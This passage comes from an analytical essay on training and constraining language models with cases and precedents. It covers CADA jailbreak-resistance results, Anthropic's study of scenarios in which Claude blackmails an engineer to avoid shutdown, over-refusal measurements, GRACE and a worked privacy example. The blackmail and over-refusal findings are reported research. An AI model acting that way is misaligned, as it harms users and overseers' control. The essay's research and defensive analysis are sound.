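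Feng and colleagues described how to build the repository, but did not train a model on it or measure whether it improved any answers. In an essay written mostly in 2024, Caputo reported that nobody had yet trained a model this way, although the Washington researchers intended to. Caputo has since begun working with them. The later published test of Case Law Grounding used precedents when making each decision, but did not train a model on them.

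### Short codes with illustrative cases

A separate group has used cases in training. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, started from deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI developed for its reasoning models. With a detailed safety policy in its prompt, a model first writes out its reasoning about a request. The developer keeps the best examples and trains the model on them with the policy removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

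Jin and colleagues suspected that a long list of rules makes models too rigid. They give the example of a cybersecurity instructor who wants students to attack a simple website hosted for the course. A model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse, although the exercise may be harmless. The right answer depends on details such as whether someone could easily use the same code against a real website.

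The paper compared two kinds of policy. The long code had objectives, rules for twelve categories of harm, default behaviours and instructions on style. The short code contained little more than an instruction to "reflect well on social norms and applicable law", and came with cases showing correct and incorrect behaviour. The cases were meant to match the category of harm when it was known. The paper's prompt template has only a placeholder for the cases, so the main text gives little idea of what a model could learn from them.

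Jin and colleagues first tried both policies as prompts, without any training. They sent 313 harmful requests to three open models, both directly and after rewriting them with two methods designed to get around safeguards. These are the percentages of attempts in which the model complied, so lower is better:

| Model and prompt | Direct request | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no safety prompt | 0.6 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
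| Llama 3 8B, long code | 2.6 | 78.3 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, short code and cases | 0.3 | 72.2 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, no safety prompt | 1.3 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, long code | 0.6 | 58.5 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, short code and cases | 0.0 | 55.2 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought 8B, no safety prompt | 6.2 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Deepthought 8B, long code | 1.6 | 55.8 | 26.9 |
| Deepthought 8B, short code and cases | 0.3 | 48.4 | 19.8 |

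The short code with cases did better than the long code in every comparison. But under attack, both prompts made the smaller Llama model much less safe than it was with no safety prompt. Both also made the larger Llama model less safe under the first attack. Under the second, the larger model was less safe with the long code, and about as safe with the short code and cases as with no safety prompt. Both prompts helped Deepthought, which its developer had trained to write out its reasoning.

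Jin and colleagues think the long code made models look for the listed harms and overlook others. This may explain why the long code did worse than the cases, but not why the cases also did worse than no guidance. Both prompts told the model to analyse the request before answering, and a weak model's analysis may lead it to comply. One of their examples suggests that the analysis did not always determine the answer. With the short code, the smaller Llama model concluded that it would give an informative response to a request about violent crime, and then refused.

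The long code also made all three models less helpful, because they refused more safe requests that can sound dangerous, such as how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. Jin and colleagues tested the models on 250 of these requests.

### Training on the cases

Jin and colleagues next fine-tuned two of the models, training them further on 500 examples, each with a harmful request, reasoning and an answer. Models trained on reasoning from the short code and cases again did better than those trained on reasoning from the long code. For the smaller Llama model, compliance under the first attack fell from 44.4 per cent to 30.5 with cases and to 38.0 with the long code. For Deepthought, the two results were almost equal, at 78.6 and 79.9 per cent, both only slightly below the original 84.0.

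Training Deepthought to give the same one-sentence refusal every time reduced this figure to 51.4 per cent, far below the figure for either kind of reasoning. But models trained this way also refused many more safe requests. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of over-refusal.

Their final method, case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), uses reinforcement learning. The model receives a harmful request along with the short code and cases, writes its reasoning, and answers. It then gets a reward r:

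- r = −1 if it complies
- r = 0 if it refuses without any reasoning
- r = 1 if it refuses and gives some reasoning

The program subtracts a running average of past rewards from r, which makes training more stable. Writing r̃ for the result, the training maximises the average of

r̃ − 0.01 · D(new model ‖ old model),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the old model. The second term discourages large changes, so that the model does not lose its other abilities.

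Jin and colleagues compared CADA with fine-tuning on the same kind of reasoning, and with preference training, which teaches a model to prefer a reasoned answer to a bare refusal. The next table gives compliance with harmful requests under each attack, and the share of safe requests that the model did not refuse:

| Model and training | First attack | Second attack | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
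| Llama 3 8B, original | 44.4% | 19.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | 30.5% | 12.2% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, preference training | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% | 89.1% |
| Deepthought 8B, original | 84.0% | 48.7% | 88.8% |
| Deepthought 8B, fine-tuning | 78.6% | 31.1% | 86.6% |
| Deepthought 8B, preference training | 81.1% | 35.1% | 90.8% |
| Deepthought 8B, CADA | 76.2% | 23.0% | 91.2% |

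CADA roughly halved the success of both attacks on the Llama model, but Deepthought still complied with three-quarters of the requests under the first attack. Both models refused slightly fewer safe requests, about three fewer out of 250 for Llama and six fewer for Deepthought. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

The experiments cannot show how much of this is due to the cases. The two policies differed in both length and the presence of cases, and Jin and colleagues did not test a short code alone or a long code with cases. They also did not apply the same reinforcement learning to the long code, so CADA's advantage over fine-tuning may come entirely from the reward, which does not depend on whether the model used a case or reasoned soundly.

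The training requests were also all harmful, so refusing was always correct. The model got no practice at distinguishing the cybersecurity instructor from a criminal, although that was the reason for introducing cases. Jin and colleagues call their cases precedents, but the cases work as examples, since the model can ignore them or give an answer inconsistent with them.

### Training on reasons

CADA taught models to refuse harmful requests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how a model behaves when it faces an ethical dilemma itself. In its fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. The researchers wanted to know which training examples improve Claude's behaviour both in these scenarios and elsewhere.

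Researchers first tried the most obvious approach, which was to train on cases like the test. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour by Claude Sonnet 4 only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, many of which discussed the model's ethics and values. Training on the best of these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and adding more data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

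But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make a problem harder to detect without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

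A much smaller set of cases worked better. In these, a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. Kutasov and colleagues created them from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's behaviour policy:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Have Claude write a difficult situation for a section, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated content, and then improve it.
3. Generate an answer that follows the constitution.
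4. Have Claude rewrite the answer with the relevant section in front of it.

This set did as well on the test as a set 28 times its size whose scenarios resembled the test's, and it did better in an audit. Omitting the last step, which mattered most, raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents looked nothing like the test. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Their impression is that teaching principles can work better than giving only examples of good behaviour, and that combining the two works best.

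The advice conversations are also cases, so this does not mean that principles beat cases. Each conversation has a situation, an answer and an explanation of the answer. Including the explanation and choosing situations that differ from those in the test seem to help. A decision alone does not show which features mattered, which is also why the reason model includes the court's reason in a precedent. But the explained answers probably differed in other ways, such as how carefully they dealt with the problem, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

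The finding also complicates Caputo's argument from Sunstein. If cases work better with reasons attached, people who agree on a decision but not on the reasons for it will have to choose one explanation to train on or include several.

### Worked examples in published policies

Developers already use examples alongside their written policies. OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior", contains many sample requests, typically with a good answer next to a bad one and sometimes with a comment on the difference. OpenAI chooses these examples itself, so they need not come from real disputes, and no procedure makes them binding on later requests.

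OpenAI also uses cases to test its models. For an earlier edition of the policy, it measured how well they followed the policy on a set of challenging prompts that language models and human experts had written together. It planned to add cases from real use. Such prompts test whether a model follows the policy, but they don't help the model decide unless OpenAI also trains on them.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a section on how models should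 use context to understand what people want. A policy that relies more on broad values also relies more on examples to show how to apply them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations all support the same answer. A reader then learns the right answer but not how to decide when the considerations conflict. A precedent in which every factor favours the winner has the same weakness, because the court did not have to weigh competing factors.

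Anthropic relies more on description. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and character that the company wants its models to have. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the 20,000-word document in training and compare it with constitutional law. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the cases came after the constitution, when Claude turned sections of it into situations and answers.

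### Who decides which similarities count

Caputo supports case-based methods but doubts that the current ones can control how a model generalises. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, as Alexander and Sherwin also argued about legal analogies. A model might learn from a set of cases about children and websites that age matters, or it might rely on another feature they share. Adding more examples could make the intended lesson clearer, but would mean more work for the people who decide them.

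The Washington researchers address this problem by asking experts to name the relevant aspects. Caputo objects that this excludes non-experts' views, and would rather have a language model vary the cases freely and let the relevant similarities emerge from people's decisions. This might reveal aspects that experts overlooked, but the variations will reflect the model's training data. HYPO's dimensions at least came from published legal sources that a critic could check.

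Caputo's more practical proposal combines principles with cases. A language model would generate several ways of applying a principle such as fairness, and someone who supports that principle would pick those that match what they mean by it. Supporters of different principles would also judge the same cases. If they reached the same decisions, developers could use those decisions without settling which principle is correct.

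Caputo (2024) admits in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, a short paper on the same idea, that a language model may mostly generate typical applications of a word, although debatable ones are more useful. Some disagreements are also about the principles themselves, and judging more cases may not resolve them. Developers would also have to decide how much weight to give each decision when two conflict. Courts have rules for this based on rank and date, but two members of the public who disagree about the mobile game company have equal standing.

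## Applying a logic of precedent to a model's behaviour policy

A language model trained on decided cases, or given them in its prompt, can still contradict them in its answers. A separate program could instead work out what the cases require, as the reason model does for courts, and let the language model give only answers that comply. Researchers have proposed such designs, but they are much further from everyday use than the training methods.

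### Norms from one decision at a time

The proposals come from machine ethics, which tries to design artificial agents whose behaviour is ethically acceptable. Some researchers write norms by hand, which makes a system's decisions easy to explain but requires the designers to foresee every exception. Others train systems on examples of human judgments. This takes less work, but it is hard to tell which norms such a system has learned. Canavotto and Horty's 2022 paper *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* proposed combining the advantages of both approaches by giving a machine decided cases and having it apply the reason model to them.

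In the system that Thölke (2024) describes in *Towards a generalized Reason Model*, the machine would first collect cases, either by observing people or by using machine learning to extract facts from documents. A reasoning program would then derive priorities from the decisions in those cases and use them to limit what the machine may do in new situations. Canavotto and Horty's examples are a robot that looks after children and a procedure for choosing who receives a donor organ.

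In a talk summarised in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), Canavotto called norms built this way "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". With the robot, for example, parents could settle one question at a time instead of writing a complete code of conduct before switching it on. Either parent could make each decision, weighing only the reasons present on that occasion.

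However, the system needs the reasons for past decisions as well as the outcomes. Thölke's main example is a shelter that decides who may adopt a dog, and he expects that a program could easily take the data from past applications. But a form that lists an applicant's income, flat and working hours next to the word "approved" does not show which of these were the shelter's reasons. Without the reasons, a program could use only the result model.

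Priorities can also settle what a general word covers. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) illustrates Horty's account of this with Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation. A motorised scooter with the same features must also count as a vehicle. A child's tricycle must not count as one, because nothing about it supports the prohibition. An ambulance has an emergency function, which no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way.

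Heydari and Leowald expect the undecided area to shrink as precedents accumulate. This is plausible for a park, where the same few kinds of vehicle recur, but less certain for a language model, because its users can always add new circumstances to a request.

Ciabattoni and Horty have since joined the AXAIS project. According to the Vienna research fund WWTF, the project aims to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain.

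### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that most AI agents pursue their goals and respect norms through a single learned policy. People affected by such an agent cannot see why it acted as it did, and have no specific rule to challenge. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment) divides the work between three modules:

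1. The moral module applies rules and priorities to the situation and lists the types of action that are permissible, such as reporting a risk of harm.
2. The decision-making module, which can contain almost any AI agent, chooses a specific action of one of these types that serves its goal.
3. The guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it does not belong to a permissible type.

A moral advisor, such as a human overseer or a committee of experts, observes the result. An advisor who objects must state what the system did, what type of action it should have taken, and why.

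The moral module uses a version of default logic that Horty developed for reasoning about reasons. Each rule links a kind of fact to a type of action. A higher-ranking rule overrides a lower-ranking one when both apply and require incompatible actions. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) developed parts of this design earlier. Dargasz explains that Horty's logic also has a version in which reasons can change the ranking, so that it depends on the context. GRACE keeps the ranking fixed until the advisor gives feedback.

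Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant. It starts with two rules, of which the second ranks higher:

- δ₁: if information is sensitive, protect it.
- δ₂: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so δ₁ applies, and δ₂ does not because the patient has made no request. The assistant cannot get help without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module then adds a third rule:

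- δ₃: if harm is foreseeable, report the risk.

The module ranks the new rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case. Only δ₁ did, so δ₃ now outranks δ₁.

The patient's next message is the same but adds a request not to intervene, so all three rules now apply. Reporting the risk takes priority over protecting the location, but it isn't ranked against following the patient's wish. The moral module therefore permits either, and the decision-making module selects one. In the example, it selects calling for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

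The advisor's feedback works much like a precedent in the reason model, since it ranks the reason that should have prevailed above the one that did. The patient's wish works like a new factor, which allows a later court to distinguish the precedent. A suicidal patient can therefore cancel the assistant's duty to get help by adding one sentence. An advisor would presumably correct this too, but only after seeing it happen, when the patient may already be dead.

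GRACE also ranks individual rules, whereas the reason model can rank combinations of factors. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) criticises Horty's default logic for having no natural way to add up reasons. GRACE can partly avoid this problem because a rule's condition may combine several facts, but someone has to supply a rule for each combination that matters.

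So far, this is mostly a design. Jahn and colleagues worked through the therapy example on paper. They also cite two proof-of-concept programs by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. They are developing a full version and plan to test how much it reduces the agent's performance, how reliably the agent respects the norms, and whether the system can learn from real human advisors.

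The guard may be the hardest part to build for a language model. A program can easily look up whether a phone number belongs to an emergency service, but a guard that checks whether a paragraph of advice respects someone's privacy has to use judgment, because the question is open-textured. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings the guard's check will be "probabilistic at best".

### An invented example: requests about a person

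The factors, requests and decisions in this example are all invented. A behaviour policy tells a language model to be helpful and to respect people's privacy. Users often ask it for information about other people, and the developer has listed four relevant factors:

| Factor | Favours | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | Answering | The information is already published |
| a2 | Answering | The user has a professional purpose |
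| d1 | Declining | The person is a private individual |
| d2 | Declining | The answer reveals where the person lives |

A reporter asks the model what a local resident said at a planning meeting. The minutes are online, so the factors are {a1, a2, d1}. The developer's reviewers decide that the model should answer because the information is already published (a1). This decision, the Minutes case, gives a1 priority over d1.

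A curious neighbour with no professional purpose then asks the same question. The factors are {a1, d1}. On the result model, the Minutes case leaves this request open, because the reporter had a strength that the neighbour lacks. On the reason model, the language model must answer, because the reviewers relied only on a1, which is present again, and a1 has already outweighed d1, the only opposing factor.

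The neighbour next asks for the resident's home address, which appears in a letter on the council's website. The factors are now {a1, d1, d2}. The language model is allowed to decline because of d2, which was absent from the Minutes case. It is not allowed to decline because of d1 alone, since that would give d1 priority over a1 and contradict the Minutes case. The reviewers decide that it should decline because of d2. This decision, the Address case, gives d2 priority over a1.

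Together, the two decisions have the following effects on later requests:

| Request | Factors | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan asks for a famous actor's published address | a1, d2 | Open | Must decline |
| A process server, who delivers court papers, asks for the resident's published address | a1, a2, d1, d2 | Open | Open, but a1 alone cannot justify answering and d1 alone cannot justify declining |
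| A recruiter asks about a private individual's unpublished work history | a2, d1 | Open | Open |

The reviewers' decision in the Address case covers the actor because they gave d2 as their only reason, even though they were not thinking about famous actors. If they had cited d1 and d2 together, the fan's request would still be undecided.

The example also allows only two responses, but a real model could tell the process server how to trace someone through official channels, or quote the letter with the address removed. Thölke points out that two outcomes are too few for general use, because a system may have to find the lesser of two bad options or the best of several good ones.

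### Where the procedure can fail

Suppose the neighbour asks for a published photograph of the resident, and the language model fails to detect the street sign and house number in it. The model lists the factors as {a1, d1}, so the Minutes case requires it to provide the photograph. The logic of precedent cannot correct a missed factor, because it starts from a finished list. Argument schemes for factor ascription could help decide whether such a photograph reveals the home, but only if someone raises the question. An advisor like the one in GRACE might notice the mistake afterwards, but changing the priorities would not correct it, because they already rank d2 above a1.

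A user may also assert a factor that is false, for example by pretending to be a process server. The legal models offer a partial remedy, since an opponent can undermine a premise by denying it, and a burden of proof can require the user to support the claim. But the resident is not there to deny anything, and the language model usually cannot verify who is typing. The developer could treat an unverified claim of a professional purpose as a separate, weaker factor, or base decisions on facts that the model can check. The Minutes case is fairly safe in this respect because a search can confirm that the minutes are online.

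The legal models handle new factors better. Suppose the neighbour mentions that the resident has a restraining order against him. The language model can decline even to summarise the minutes, and can distinguish the Minutes case because that case involved no such order. Somebody still has to add the new factor to the list, decide which side it favours, and check whether it was also present in older cases.

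New factors can also help a dishonest user. The Address case requires the language model to refuse the neighbour's request for the address, but he could ask again, claiming to be the resident's brother and to be planning a surprise party. No precedent covers a family tie, so the language model is no longer bound to refuse. The reason model permits either answer and has no default, because it leaves the decision to a judge. A developer could add a default, such as declining or asking a human reviewer whenever the new factors all favour the user. This would prevent the trick but would also delay or refuse some legitimate requests.

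Precedents may also conflict. Suppose another reviewer, unaware of the Minutes case, handles a request with the same factors, {a1, a2, d1}, and declines it because of d1. If the curious neighbour then asks about the minutes, Canavotto's rule for inconsistent precedents permits either response, because one decision supports each. The other precedents remain usable, but two neighbours who ask the same question may get different answers. Courts settle such conflicts by the rank of the court and the date of the decision, and a developer could similarly let a senior panel make the final decision.

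Thölke expects conflicts in a childminding robot's case base if several sets of parents fill in questionnaires, because the parents will have different priorities. The robot could keep a separate case base for each family, but a developer that wants a single standard of privacy for all its users has to choose between the conflicting decisions.

Alcaraz and colleagues avoid this choice by treating decisions as evidence of how much each reason weighs. Their program tries many sets of numerical weights, then repeatedly combines and alters the ones that best reproduce the decisions. They tested it on artificial cases involving 50 considerations. Even when each training case had a 40 per cent chance of its correct answer being replaced by a random one, the program was right in 90 to 95 per cent of new cases. Part of this success came from the structure of the cases, which the program was given,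 since it was still right in 62 to 73 per cent of cases when every consideration had equal weight. For real cases, experts would have to describe that structure. Learned weights also bind the model less, because enough other cases can outweigh the Minutes case without anyone deciding to overrule it.

A later reader may also narrow a recorded reason. A reviewer who wants to refuse the neighbour might claim that the Minutes case depended on publication *and* a professional purpose. The case would then no longer settle the neighbour's request. Mullins proposes reserving such changes for those with the power to overrule. A developer can enforce this more strictly than a legal system by storing each reason as a set of factors that only an authorised panel can edit.

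But this does not settle what the factors mean. If the language model classifies a page behind a login as not "already published", it narrows the Minutes case without changing the record. Decisions about when a factor is present can reduce the model's freedom to do this, although they also contain general words.

### What courts have and a developer may lack

The legal models assume that two opposing parties will look for weaknesses in each other's arguments. In the privacy example, the user argues for an answer and nobody speaks for the resident. A second language model could act as the resident's lawyer and look for missed factors and distinctions. But unlike a real lawyer, it couldn't ask the resident questions, which might reveal that the neighbour had made threats.

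Courts usually publish their reasons. A developer has some grounds for keeping its decisions private, because real requests contain personal information and a detailed list of justifications that had worked would help people invent false ones. But users cannot challenge a precedent they have never seen, and outsiders cannot check whether the developer follows it. Publishing anonymised or invented versions of the cases would solve part of this problem.

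A party who loses in court can often appeal. Jahn and colleagues want people to be able to contest GRACE's rules, but its moral advisor always makes the final decision. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, which may change the answer but does not correct the precedent. The resident may never learn that anyone asked. Without some form of appeal, a mistaken decision can keep determining answers for a long time.

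Courts also have legal authority to settle disputes, so their decisions bind even when they are wrong. A developer can decide how its own model behaves, but this does not give its reviewers special standing to decide how much privacy the resident should have. In GRACE, the advisor could be a user, a group of experts, or a set of principles from public debate. These advisors might rank the same reasons very differently, and the logic would work equally well with any of their rankings.

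A developer may also have less reason than a court to stand by its mistakes. People rely on court decisions when they sign contracts and make investments, but few users make plans based on how a model answered someone else. Companies that build products on the model do rely on its behaviour, but the developer could give them notice of a change. It therefore seems reasonable for developers to overrule their precedents more freely than courts do, as long as they do it openly and not whenever a result is inconvenient, since their precedents would then no longer constrain them.

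In other respects, developers are better placed than courts. A court has to wait for a dispute, whereas a developer can decide hypothetical cases before releasing a model. The designers of a therapy assistant could test both of the patient's messages in advance. A program can also compare each proposed decision with the entire case base and list every contradiction before the decision takes effect.

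### Trained judgment and recorded reasons

Given these difficulties, a developer might prefer to leave hard cases to the language model's trained judgment. A model may recognise that a restraining order matters even if nobody has listed it as a factor. It can consider how old an address is, or find a response between answering and declining. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on explained cases can also improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Precedents will leave many requests undecided, however carefully the developer records them. GRACE relies on trained judgment here too, since its decision-making module resolves the conflicts that the moral module cannot. In the therapy example, the decision-making module can estimate how likely the patient is to come to harm.

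The main reply is that recorded reasons make decisions easier to check. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can offer no real justification for a decision except that it maximised the reward. If a person serves us a vegan lunch, we may be satisfied if they say they thought it was the right thing to do. Knoks and Slavkovik think we would be less ready to accept that answer from a machine.

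They also distinguish a right action from an appropriate response to the situation. Donating to Doctors Without Borders is an appropriate response if the donor gives because people are dying, but not if the donor gives because most of the doctors have brown eyes.

This difference matters for predicting what a model will do next. Suppose it correctly refuses to give the neighbour the resident's address. If it refused because the answer would reveal where someone lives, it has followed the precedents. If it refused because the resident is a private individual, it will probably also refuse to summarise the minutes, which would be a mistake. The refusal looks the same in both cases, but a recorded reason would let a reviewer find the error early. In the current design, GRACE's advisor gives feedback only on impermissible actions, so it would have to check the reasons behind correct actions too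 to find this error.

Heydari and Leowald call a system auditable if a reviewer can see which rule it applied to which facts at each step, and where it exercised judgment. A program that applies the reason model can record this. It can show that the Minutes case required one answer and that no precedent settled another.

A recorded reason is less useful if it had no influence on the decision. A language model can write that it declined because of d2 when something else in the request caused the refusal. GRACE's record is more reliable, because the moral module's conclusions determine which actions the guard allows. But in the cases that most need judgment, where the module permits two conflicting actions, its record does not explain the choice between them.

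Even then, a developer can hold the model to the reason it gives. Suppose the model refuses the process server's request and cites d2. A program can check that this reason is consistent with the Minutes and Address cases, and reviewers can approve the decision as a new precedent. If the model later drafts an answer giving a resident's address to another process server in the same position, the program can detect the contradiction and block the answer, whatever caused the original refusal.
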